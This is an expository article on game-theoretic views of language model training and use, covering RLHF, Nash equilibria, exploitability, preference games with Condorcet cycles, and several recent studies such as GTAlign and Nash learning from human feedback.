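# Language model training and interaction as games: equilibria, self-play and exploitability

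## What are policies, rewards, equilibria and exploitability?

Language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time. Developers usually describe their training as a problem for a single learner, in which a procedure adjusts the model until it earns a high numerical reward. Training can also be described using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. A game has several players, such as two models answering the same prompt or an attacker and a defender, and each player has its own reward. That reward depends on what the other players do, so a learner can't simply look for the behaviour with the highest reward. Researchers look instead for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no player gains by changing alone. They judge how far a behaviour is from equilibrium by working out how badly a well-prepared opponent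 could beat it.

### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, where the situation is the temperature of the room and the actions are switching the heater on or off. A language model fits the same definition. The situation is the text so far, the actions are the tokens (words or fragments of words) that could come next, and the model assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these along a sequence gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

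π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model is a policy over next tokens and also a policy over complete responses. Researchers who study human preferences mostly take the second view, in which each response is one action.

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The loss (the number that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, summed over the text. The model learns to imitate the text and has no opponent. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt but doesn't reliably answer it. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

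Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict only the responses. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pre-training. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT in 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe, in 2024. The fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference policy, written π_ref. Later training starts from this policy and keeps the new policy close to it.

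Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the scores account for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

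P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers fit the scores to predict comparisons but then use them to train a policy, and the resulting policy may not be the best one available.

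That last step raises the policy's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the new policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy optimized too strongly for the score starts to produce nonsense, and Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms. β sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed reward model, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference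 policy produces just two responses, equally often, with scores one point apart. The higher-scoring response gets 73% of the probability at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.25.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's output, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The standard set-up for both methods has a single learner and no opponent that adapts to beat it.

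### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of policies open to each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's policies. (Payoff and reward mean the same thing.) Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, use this definition for training problems with any number of parties: player i picks a policy πᵢ and receives uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ). Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest example that shows everything of interest. Two players choose at the same moment, and the first player's payoffs, with that player's choice on the left, are:

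| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The second player gets the same numbers with the signs reversed. This game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to another fixed total, and subtracting half the total from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing how anyone should play. A contest between two responses, where each side's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response, is constant-sum with a total of 1. In a general-sum game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as with a buyer and a seller who both want a deal but disagree about the price.

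A best response is the policy that earns most against a given, fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player i. If the inequality holds to within a small ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

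No pair of fixed choices in rock-paper-scissors passes this test, because at least one player could always do better by switching. The players need mixed strategies, which are policies that choose actions at random with set probabilities. If both players choose each option one time in three, every option earns zero on average and neither player gains by changing. That is the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) applies the theorem to versions with any finite number of options.

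Mixing only helps because the players can't see each other's choice. Suppose the first player writes a choice on a card and lays it face down before the second player moves. The second player can't tell which of three possible situations they are in, and these three situations form one information set. A policy has to use the same probabilities throughout an information set, since it can't depend on a fact the player doesn't have. If the card is face up, the information set splits into three, and the second player can win every round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes an information set in poker as all the deals that differ only in the opponent's private cards. Chess and Go have no hidden facts, so every information set holds a single position.

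Order of play also matters in a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a policy and the other responds. The leader looks for the policy that earns the leader the highest reward after the follower has responded. Committing to a policy can reveal less than announcing an action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to choosing each action with probability one third, then draws in secret, tells the opponent nothing useful.

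### The minimax theorem and its limits

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions: there is always a mixed strategy that a player can announce at no cost. Write u₁ for the first player's payoff. Then

max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)] = v

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second picks the most damaging reply; on the right, the order is reversed. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the left side can't exceed the right. If rock-paper-scissors players couldn't randomize, the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. Mixed strategies make the two sides equal, and the number they both equal, v, is called the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

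An equilibrium policy therefore guarantees the first player at least v on average, and the second at least −v, against any opponent, even one who has studied the policy in advance. Every equilibrium of the game has the same value v. Equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that one player's policy from one equilibrium and the opponent's policy from another also form an equilibrium. This is because two policies form an equilibrium exactly when each secures its own player's share of the value (v or −v) in the worst case (Ganzfried, 2026, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*). This condition applies to each policy separately, so the players don't need to coordinate on which equilibrium to play.

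All of these results require two players with opposed payoffs. Suppose instead that two teams each choose a data format, A or B. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, where each team picks A with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average.) The equilibria give different payoffs, so the game has no single value. If one team plays its part of the A equilibrium and the other plays its part of the B equilibrium, each follows an equilibrium policy but both get nothing, so interchangeability and the guaranteed payoff fail too.

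The same problem arises with three players, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. If we add a bystander to the format game who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the teams' total, the three payoffs always sum to zero, but the teams face the same choices and payoffs as before.

Nash's theorem still holds in these games, so an equilibrium exists, but it can be hard to find. Ganzfried notes that algorithms can find one in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games, while the problem is PPAD-hard for general-sum and multiplayer games, which is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm works for all of them. Exact solving can be slow even for three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card each and a single round of betting. One exact solver needed 1.1 seconds for a four-card deck and had not solved the five-card version after 8 hours.

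Von Neumann's theorem assumes that a player can adopt any mixture of its actions. A player with a small table of strategies can do this, but a neural network can only represent the policies that some setting of its weights produces, and a mixture of two such policies may not be one of them. The theorem describes the ideal policies over responses, but doesn't guarantee that training will get a network to one.

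### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy is the gap between the value of the game and what the policy earns against the opponent that does it most harm:

exploitability(π₁) = v − min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

It is zero for equilibrium policies and positive for all others. Consider a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An opponent who always plays paper beats the rock half the time and loses to the scissors a fifth of the time, so the player averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 per round. The other constant opponents do worse:

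| Player's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the constant opponents is enough, because the player's result against a mixed opponent is an average of its results against constant ones, and so can't be worse than the worst of those.

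An unexploitable player can still fail to take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the uniform player earns nothing on average, while paper would earn one point per round. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent who played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those habits persist, scissors earns an average of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 per round, but a player who always plays scissors has an exploitability of 1.

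For a pair of policies, the duality gap adds up what both sides could gain by best-responding:

duality gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁, π₂′)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds and subtracts v to show that the gap is the exploitability of π₁ plus the exploitability of π₂. Since v cancels, computing the gap doesn't require knowing the value of the game. When a policy plays a copy of itself in a symmetric game, the gap is twice its exploitability, so it is 0.6 for two copies of the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

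Comparing exploitability figures across papers takes some care, because authors combine the players' possible gains in different ways and call each result exploitability. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum of the gains. Timbers and colleagues divide that sum by the number of players, as do Li, Schultz and colleagues in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Ganzfried uses the largest gain that any one player could make. If the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 player faces a uniform one, the sum is 0.3, the average is 0.15 and the maximum is 0.3.

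The same sums can be computed for general-sum games and for any number of players, and they are still zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium. In these games, however, they measure only the players' incentive to change policy. For example, the sum is zero when two teams both choose format A, even though either team would lose its entire reward if the other switched.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires an exact best response, which means searching the entire game tree. This is impractical in a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an exploiter with reinforcement learning and search, which is possible because a game against a fixed opponent is an ordinary single-learner problem. The exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter would win.

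Their results show why one opponent is a poor test. In Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, a trained agent lost only 0.72 per game to an opponent built by an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Exact best responses to the same agent gained 4.78 in total over the two seats, slightly more than they gained against a player choosing at random, and the trained exploiter gained 4.46. The exploiter did less well in a form of Texas hold'em with simplified betting, where it won 1.61 big blinds per game from a player who only calls, while a perfect exploiter would have won 2.33. A small win for an attacker therefore doesn't show whether the policy is sound or the attacker is weak. The search for an exploit is harder in free text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens.

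## In what sense is a conversation with a language model a game?

Researchers often give language models games to play. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests that use payoff matrices, auctions and the party game Werewolf. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) makes the broader claim that an ordinary chat is already a two-player game, and that every stage of training teaches the model to play as the second player.

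### The game tree

Liu and colleagues define the game as a tuple, G = ⟨N, S, Z, A, P, T, r⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning in a conversation |
|---|---|
| N | The players: 1 is the user, 2 is the model |
| S | The states, which are all the possible texts so far |
| Z | The terminal states, which are finished conversations |
| A(s) | The actions in state s, which are the tokens in the vocabulary |
| P(s) | The player whose turn it is |
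| T(s, a) | The next state, which is the text s with the token a added |
| rᵢ(s, a) | The reward player i receives when a follows s |

The states form a tree, with the empty text at the root and one branch for each possible next token. A player keeps adding tokens until it produces a special token that ends its turn. Both players can receive rewards on either player's turn. Player i's return is the sum of its rewards over a conversation. The expected return, Rᵢ(π₁, π₂), is the average of that return over all possible conversations, each weighted by the product of the probabilities that the two players gave to its tokens.

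Liu and colleagues treat attacks on a model as zero-sum games, and most everyday use as cooperative games in which both players get the same return. The equilibrium condition is Nash's, with one line for each player:

R₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ R₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every user policy π₁

R₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ R₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every model policy π₂

Both players can see the whole text, as chess players can see the whole board. If conversations have a maximum length, one could in principle work backwards from the last token to find an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. In practice, the tree of possible conversations is far too large for anyone to do this.

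### Holding the user fixed

Now suppose that the user's policy π₁ never changes, and look only at the states in which the model has to act. If the model adds an ordinary token, the next state is the old text plus that token. If it ends its turn, the user sends some message m with probability π₁(m | s), and the next state is the old text plus m. These probabilities depend on the text but not on how the model plans to behave later, so to the model the user is like a set of dice. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard single-learner problem, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Only one policy is left to choose:

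maximise over π₂: R₂(π₁, π₂), with π₁ fixed

By definition, the policy that solves this is a best response to π₁.

Ordinary RLHF is usually the same problem with each conversation limited to one prompt and one response. The "user" is then a population, equivalent to a single policy that picks a person at random and sends that person's message. Training moves the model towards a best response to this population, with the reward model's score minus the KL penalty as the payoff.

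The model's best response depends on the population of users. Suppose that 70% of the people who write "it won't turn on" mean their phone and 30% mean their router. A correct answer is worth 1 to both sides and a wrong one is worth 0. Asking which device they mean takes time, so it is worth 0.6. Assuming that the message is about a phone is worth 0.7 on average, so it is the best response. If users were split evenly between the two devices, that assumption would be worth only 0.5, and the model should ask.

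### What the game view predicts

Much of the framework restates language model training in game terms. Liu and colleagues describe pre-training as behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce recorded actions. They treat documents as logs of old games, in which questions are the first player's moves and answers are the second's, so pre-training imitates an average second player. Supervised fine-tuning then imitates a good second player, using answers written by human experts. The calculation is still the next-token loss, with "state" and "action" written in place of "text" and "token".

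The phrase "an average second player" is also incomplete. The pre-training loss covers every token of a document, including the questions, so a base model learns to imitate both players. This fits Lambert's example of a base model that follows one question with more questions.

Other statements could turn out to be false. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewriting raw text as questions and answers might improve pre-training, and leave the question to experiment. They also expect prompts from a deliberately trained first player to make better training data than prompts from typical users, which follows naturally from the reduction above: a best response is only as general as the users it responds to. Their boldest prediction is that a model and an adversarial user, with enough training against each other, will converge to a Nash equilibrium. They offer no proof of this. (In *Toward Optimal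 LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues, who include Liu and Li, train such an adversary.)

They attribute hallucination to the lack of a world model for checking facts. This explanation depends little on the game, since someone could accept it without knowing any game theory.

### Users who adapt and goals that stay hidden

People learn how an assistant behaves and change what they write. In the phone and router example, suppose users can name their device, but the effort lowers their payoff by 0.1. Once the model answers every vague message as if it were about a phone, router owners get nothing by being vague and 0.9 by naming the router, so they name it. Vague messages now come only from phone owners, the model's answers are always right, and neither side gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. But the training data no longer matches what users write, since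 30% of its vague messages were about routers.

Adaptation helped both sides here, but it doesn't always. People also learn which phrasings get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse.

The reverse convention is an equilibrium too. If the model takes every vague message to be about a router, phone owners will name their phones. Users' average payoff is 0.97 under the first convention and 0.93 under the second, but the model earns 1 under both, so a developer who looks only at the model's reward can't tell which is better. Models don't reliably find the better equilibrium by themselves. Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* that populations of models in repeated games often settle on equilibria with low total payoffs, and they train a separate controller to steer the models.

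In practice, developers don't observe the user's reward, R₁. They can still pose the single-agent problem, because it needs only R₂, which the reward model supplies. But they can check only the model's line of the equilibrium condition, and they have to guess how people will adapt to a new model. Hidden goals also change the structure of the game. A phone owner and a router owner can send the same words, so for the model the two cases belong to one information set, and the comparison with chess no longer holds. Sun, Liu and Li treat this as an extension of their game and use it to explain why detailed prompts help.

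A helper can sometimes learn to act optimally without seeing the reward. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies two agents who want to minimize the same cost, which only one of them knows. The helper sees the other agent's actions but never the cost or its slope, yet the paper's algorithm provably converges to optimal policies. The proof assumes that the slope changes gradually and is zero only where the cost is lowest. In the paper's tests, with people and with a reinforcement learning agent balancing a pole on a cart, each action was a number or a short list of numbers. Nobody has shown that conversations meet these conditions, and a user and a company don't always want the same thing.

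### A payoff matrix for the user and the assistant

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, give the user and the model separate payoffs and have the model reason about both. Their illustration has these numbers, with the user's payoff first:

| | Direct answer | Answer plus follow-up question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague question** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Detailed question** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

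The only equilibrium is a vague question with a direct answer, which gives each side a payoff of 1. Zhu and colleagues call this game a prisoner's dilemma and write that each player has an incentive to defect from the better outcome, in which each gets 3. Under the payoffs they give, only the user has that incentive. Switching to a vague question would raise the user's payoff from 3 to 4, but the model is already giving its best reply to a detailed question.

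The order of play also matters. If the user writes first and the model reads the message before replying, a detailed question earns the user 3 and a vague one earns 1. A user who looks ahead will write the detailed question, which removes the dilemma. Zhu and colleagues instead treat the rows as the user's next message, so the model moves first and can get at most 1 in a single round. Their remedy takes several turns. The model asks a clarifying question at a small immediate loss, the user responds with detail, and the model can then give the answer worth 3 to both.

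In use, a GTAlign model writes out some reasoning, fills in its own payoff matrix for the same six combinations, picks the action with the best joint outcome, and then replies. Like a planner, it selects a combination of actions for both sides, without checking whether the user would rather switch to a different action.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on writing, mathematics, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, with a larger model as judge. The reward was √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L the model's. If either is zero, so is the reward. They set the weights by hand:

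| | Answer quality | Length | Short reasoning | Correct reasoning format | Quality of payoff matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User (U)** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – |
| **Model (L)** | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |

40% of the "model's welfare" is a score for following the GTAlign procedure. This welfare measure is a list of things the developers want, and it isn't evidence about a model's preferences.

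On the four test sets, √(U × L) came out on average 7.2% higher than under the best alternative reward, and answer quality 4.9% higher. The users' side of the result is less flattering. A model trained on U alone achieved higher user welfare on three of the four sets, for example 0.751 against 0.622 on safety prompts. It also mostly dropped the required format, and still scored 0.900 for its answers to the ambiguous questions, against GTAlign's 0.923. On those questions, at least, writing out a payoff matrix can't account for much of the quality. (On safety prompts the gap was wide, 0.725 against 0.980, but the two models had different rewards as well as different formats.)

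Three human raters gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, against 3.73 for the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning. They didn't rate the models trained with other rewards, so the ratings aren't evidence that the joint reward caused the improvement.

An operator can also change the payoffs without retraining. Zhu and colleagues stopped the model after it had written its payoff matrix, subtracted a charge for tokens from the user's payoffs, and let the model continue. It then answered directly where it had previously asked for clarification. They acknowledge that a provider could use the same method to favour itself.

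### Models that compete for an audience

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, remove the user from the game. Their players are M language models running social media accounts, and each decides which human groups to align with. For every group d there is a model ν_d, trained on that group's text. Player m chooses weights that sum to one, and its policy is the weighted mixture:

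π_m(y | x) = Σ_d w_{m,d} × ν_d(y | x)

This shrinks an enormous set of policies to a handful of numbers. The payoff has three parts:

u_m = β_A Σ_d a_d w_{m,d} − β_I Σ_{i<j} c_ij (w_{m,i} + w_{m,j})² − β_D Σ_{k≠m} Σ_d w_{m,d} w_{k,d}

The first term rewards a player for serving large groups. It uses a_d, the group's share of the population, as a proxy for attention. The second is meant to penalize inconsistency, where c_ij measures how much the models of groups i and j disagree. The third penalizes overlap with other players. The three β values represent the platform's incentives, which Wang and colleagues assume are the same for everyone.

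They prove that, outside a few exceptional settings, there is at most one equilibrium in which every player gives every group some weight. All players choose the same weights in it:

w\* = [2β_I C + (M − 1)β_D I]⁻¹ (β_A a − λ1)

Here C is the matrix form of the disagreement penalty, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a list of ones, and λ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. If the formula gives a zero or negative weight, no such equilibrium exists.

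Wang and colleagues then computed w\* over a grid of incentives and counted a group as excluded when its weight fell below 5%. On text labelled by personality trait, exclusion occurred in 4.5% of the grid for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 0.5% for the ordinary version. Among 7B models, it occurred in 3.7% of the grid for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2% for two ordinary models. In one example, a stronger penalty on overlap removed most of the exclusion.

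The language models supplied the disagreement scores and the formula determined everything else, so no model played this game. The finding about reasoning models therefore concerns how much their fine-tuned copies disagree, and doesn't show that reasoning models choose to ignore anyone.

Wang and colleagues find that groups in the middle survive best and discordant ones vanish first, but part of this result also follows from how the payoff is defined. In an example with three groups, A and B agree completely and C disagrees with both by 1. A player that serves only C is perfectly consistent, yet its penalty is (0 + 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 2. If it splits its weight evenly between A and C, it is inconsistent, but its penalty is only 1.25. The formula penalizes a player for serving an unusual group, whether or not the player mixes that group with others.

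The restriction to equilibria with no zero weights also matters. With two players and two groups of equal size, the inconsistency penalty is the same whatever the players do, so only overlap counts. The formula finds the equilibrium in which both players split their weight evenly. There is also an equilibrium in which each player serves a different group, with no overlap and higher payoffs for both. Wang and colleagues set such cases aside because they treat a zero weight as excluding a group, but here each group has a player devoted to it.

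### Agents that can copy from one another

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) put real language models in a setting where each has its own tasks and reward. In every round, an agent can search for a better way of working, copy what a peer is using, or skip learning, before it acts. Searching, copying and acting all draw on the same token budget. Searching uses a lot of that budget, and copying lets an agent benefit from someone else's search. Each agent is therefore better off if the others search, but if they all copy, none of them finds a better way of working.

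The comparison is with agents that can't see one another, at the same total cost. In the simpler experiment, ten agents spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A hand-written algorithm earned about 0.26 more per round when it could observe peers, so the information was worth having. Three language models gained no clear advantage from it:

| Model | Change in reward at equal token cost |
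|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When GPT-OSS-20B's agents used a copied option, it was better than anything they had found alone in 93% of comparable cases. But its populations tried fewer options overall, and Qwen's agents sometimes spent so long deciding whom to copy that they ran out of tokens before acting. Jha and colleagues tried reserving tokens for action and, separately, forcing some independent search. Each change fixed the problem it targeted, but neither gave social agents a reliable lead, so too little searching is at most part of the explanation.

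In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions that a model reads before a task. At equal cost, observing peers again gave no clear accuracy advantage over learning independently (+0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and +0.98 ± 0.85 for GLM-5.3-Flash). However, GLM improved sooner when it observed peers, and GPT-OSS used about a third fewer tokens for learning. Agents built on each other's work, but drew on few sources. By the end, all five skill files in a typical GPT-OSS group descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five separate revisions when the agents worked alone.

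Timing mattered for GLM. Jha and colleagues gave each agent exactly four chances to observe, and agents that spread them across the run finished 2.4 points above those that used them all in the first ten rounds. Peers need time to produce something worth copying. A controller that chose at random between revising and copying finished within about a point of a full solo search's accuracy. It used over 75% fewer learning tokens, though part of the saving came from skipping the evaluation that every new revision requires.

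## Why replace a reward score with a contest between answers?

In standard RLHF, the reward model takes one answer and produces one number. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a preference model, which takes two answers and produces the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then becomes a contest in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its answer. The first argument for this change is that some preferences cannot be reproduced by any set of scores.

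### What one score per answer leaves out

One answer beats another if more than half of people prefer it. Scores put all answers in a single order, so if A beats B and B beats C, A has to beat C. Real preferences needn't follow this rule, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The Bradley-Terry model also uses the first two preferences to fix the share of people who prefer A to C. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and the model has to predict that 69% prefer A to C.

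A group can break the rule even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with these three rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | C | A | B |
| **Person 2** | B | C | A |
| **Person 3** | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one.

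Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when the answers contain no Condorcet cycle. But developers choose scores by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which can get the order wrong even when no cycle exists.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two. But across all pairs and all people, red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. The fitted scores follow this count, so red gets the highest reward.

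Munos and colleagues show that when the reward scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted win rate against the answers in the data equals its actual win rate. If the data covers all pairs equally, the scores therefore rank answers by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits the general result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

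The scores also depend on which other answers are in the data. Without green, blue beats red three to two and gets the higher score, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of an existing option changes the winner. A preference model avoids this in principle, because the share of people who prefer blue to red is the same whatever else is in the data. With limited data, the network's estimate can still depend on which pairs were in the training data.

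### The preference game

Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a random person prefers y to y′ as an answer to prompt x. For two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y′ from π′

The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′) and the second's is 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the game is constant-sum. The equilibrium policy is the one with the best worst case:

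π\* = the policy π that maximises [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

People prefer this policy's answers at least half the time, whatever the opposing policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. A policy that faces a copy of itself wins exactly half the time. Its worst opponent therefore holds it to 1/2 or less, and the max-min value is at most 1/2.
2. A player who replies to a known opponent can copy that opponent and get 1/2. The min-max value is therefore at least 1/2.
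3. The minimax theorem makes the two values equal, so both are 1/2.

Since π\* achieves the max-min value, P(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′. The guarantee also holds for each prompt, as long as the policy's answer to one prompt doesn't restrict its answers to others. If π\* lost to an opponent on one prompt, that opponent could copy π\* on every other prompt and win overall.

In the three-person cycle, any policy that always gives the same answer wins less than half the time against some other policy. A policy that always gives A wins only a third of the time against one that always gives C, so its exploitability is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half the time against every policy.

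The two objectives can disagree even when Bradley-Terry scores describe preferences perfectly. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, the scores are 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃, and the policy must produce y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. A policy that mixes y₁ and y₂ in that ratio has an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving y₃, but people prefer y₃ to the mixture slightly more than half the time (50 times in 99). Without the restriction, y₂ is best on both measures. A KL penalty can act as a softer version of this restriction because it penalizes a policy for departing from the reference policy's proportions.

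Munos and colleagues add such a penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The results below are for the game without the penalty unless they mention one.

### Three answers and three types of people

To compare the two methods on a divided population, Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people who each care about one pair of answers. On the other two pairs they choose at random. A small number e shifts the sizes of the groups:

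| Type | Always prefers | Share of people | Share if e = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | y₂ to y₁ | 1/3 − e | 30% |
| **2** | y₁ to y₃ | 1/3 + e/2 | 35% |
| **3** | y₃ to y₂ | 1/3 + e/2 | 35% |

With e = 1/30, all of type 1 and half of everyone else choose y₂ over y₁, for a total of 65%. The same calculation gives 67.5% for y₁ over y₃ and for y₃ over y₂, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

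Averaged over comparisons with the other two answers, y₁ wins 51.25% of the time, y₃ wins 50% and y₂ wins 48.75%. The reward model gives y₁ the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score alone produces y₁ every time. If e is −1/30, y₁ and y₂ swap ranks and the policy produces y₂ every time. The switch happens at e = 0, so a tiny change in the population's make-up can replace one answer with another for everyone.

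The equilibrium has to leave an opponent with nothing to gain from any answer. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be its probabilities. The margin of each contest (the share who prefer the winner minus the share who prefer the loser) equals the share of the type that cares about it. An opponent who always gives y₁ gains 0.35 × p₃ from beating y₃ and loses 0.30 × p₂ to y₂. The other two answers give similar conditions:

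- against y₁: 0.35 p₃ = 0.30 p₂
- against y₂: 0.30 p₁ = 0.35 p₃
- against y₃: 0.35 p₂ = 0.35 p₁

The solution is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). In general it is (1/3 + e/2, 1/3 + e/2, 1/3 − e), which changes smoothly with e. It wins exactly half the time against each answer, while the reward-maximising policy loses 65% of the time to a policy that always gives y₂.

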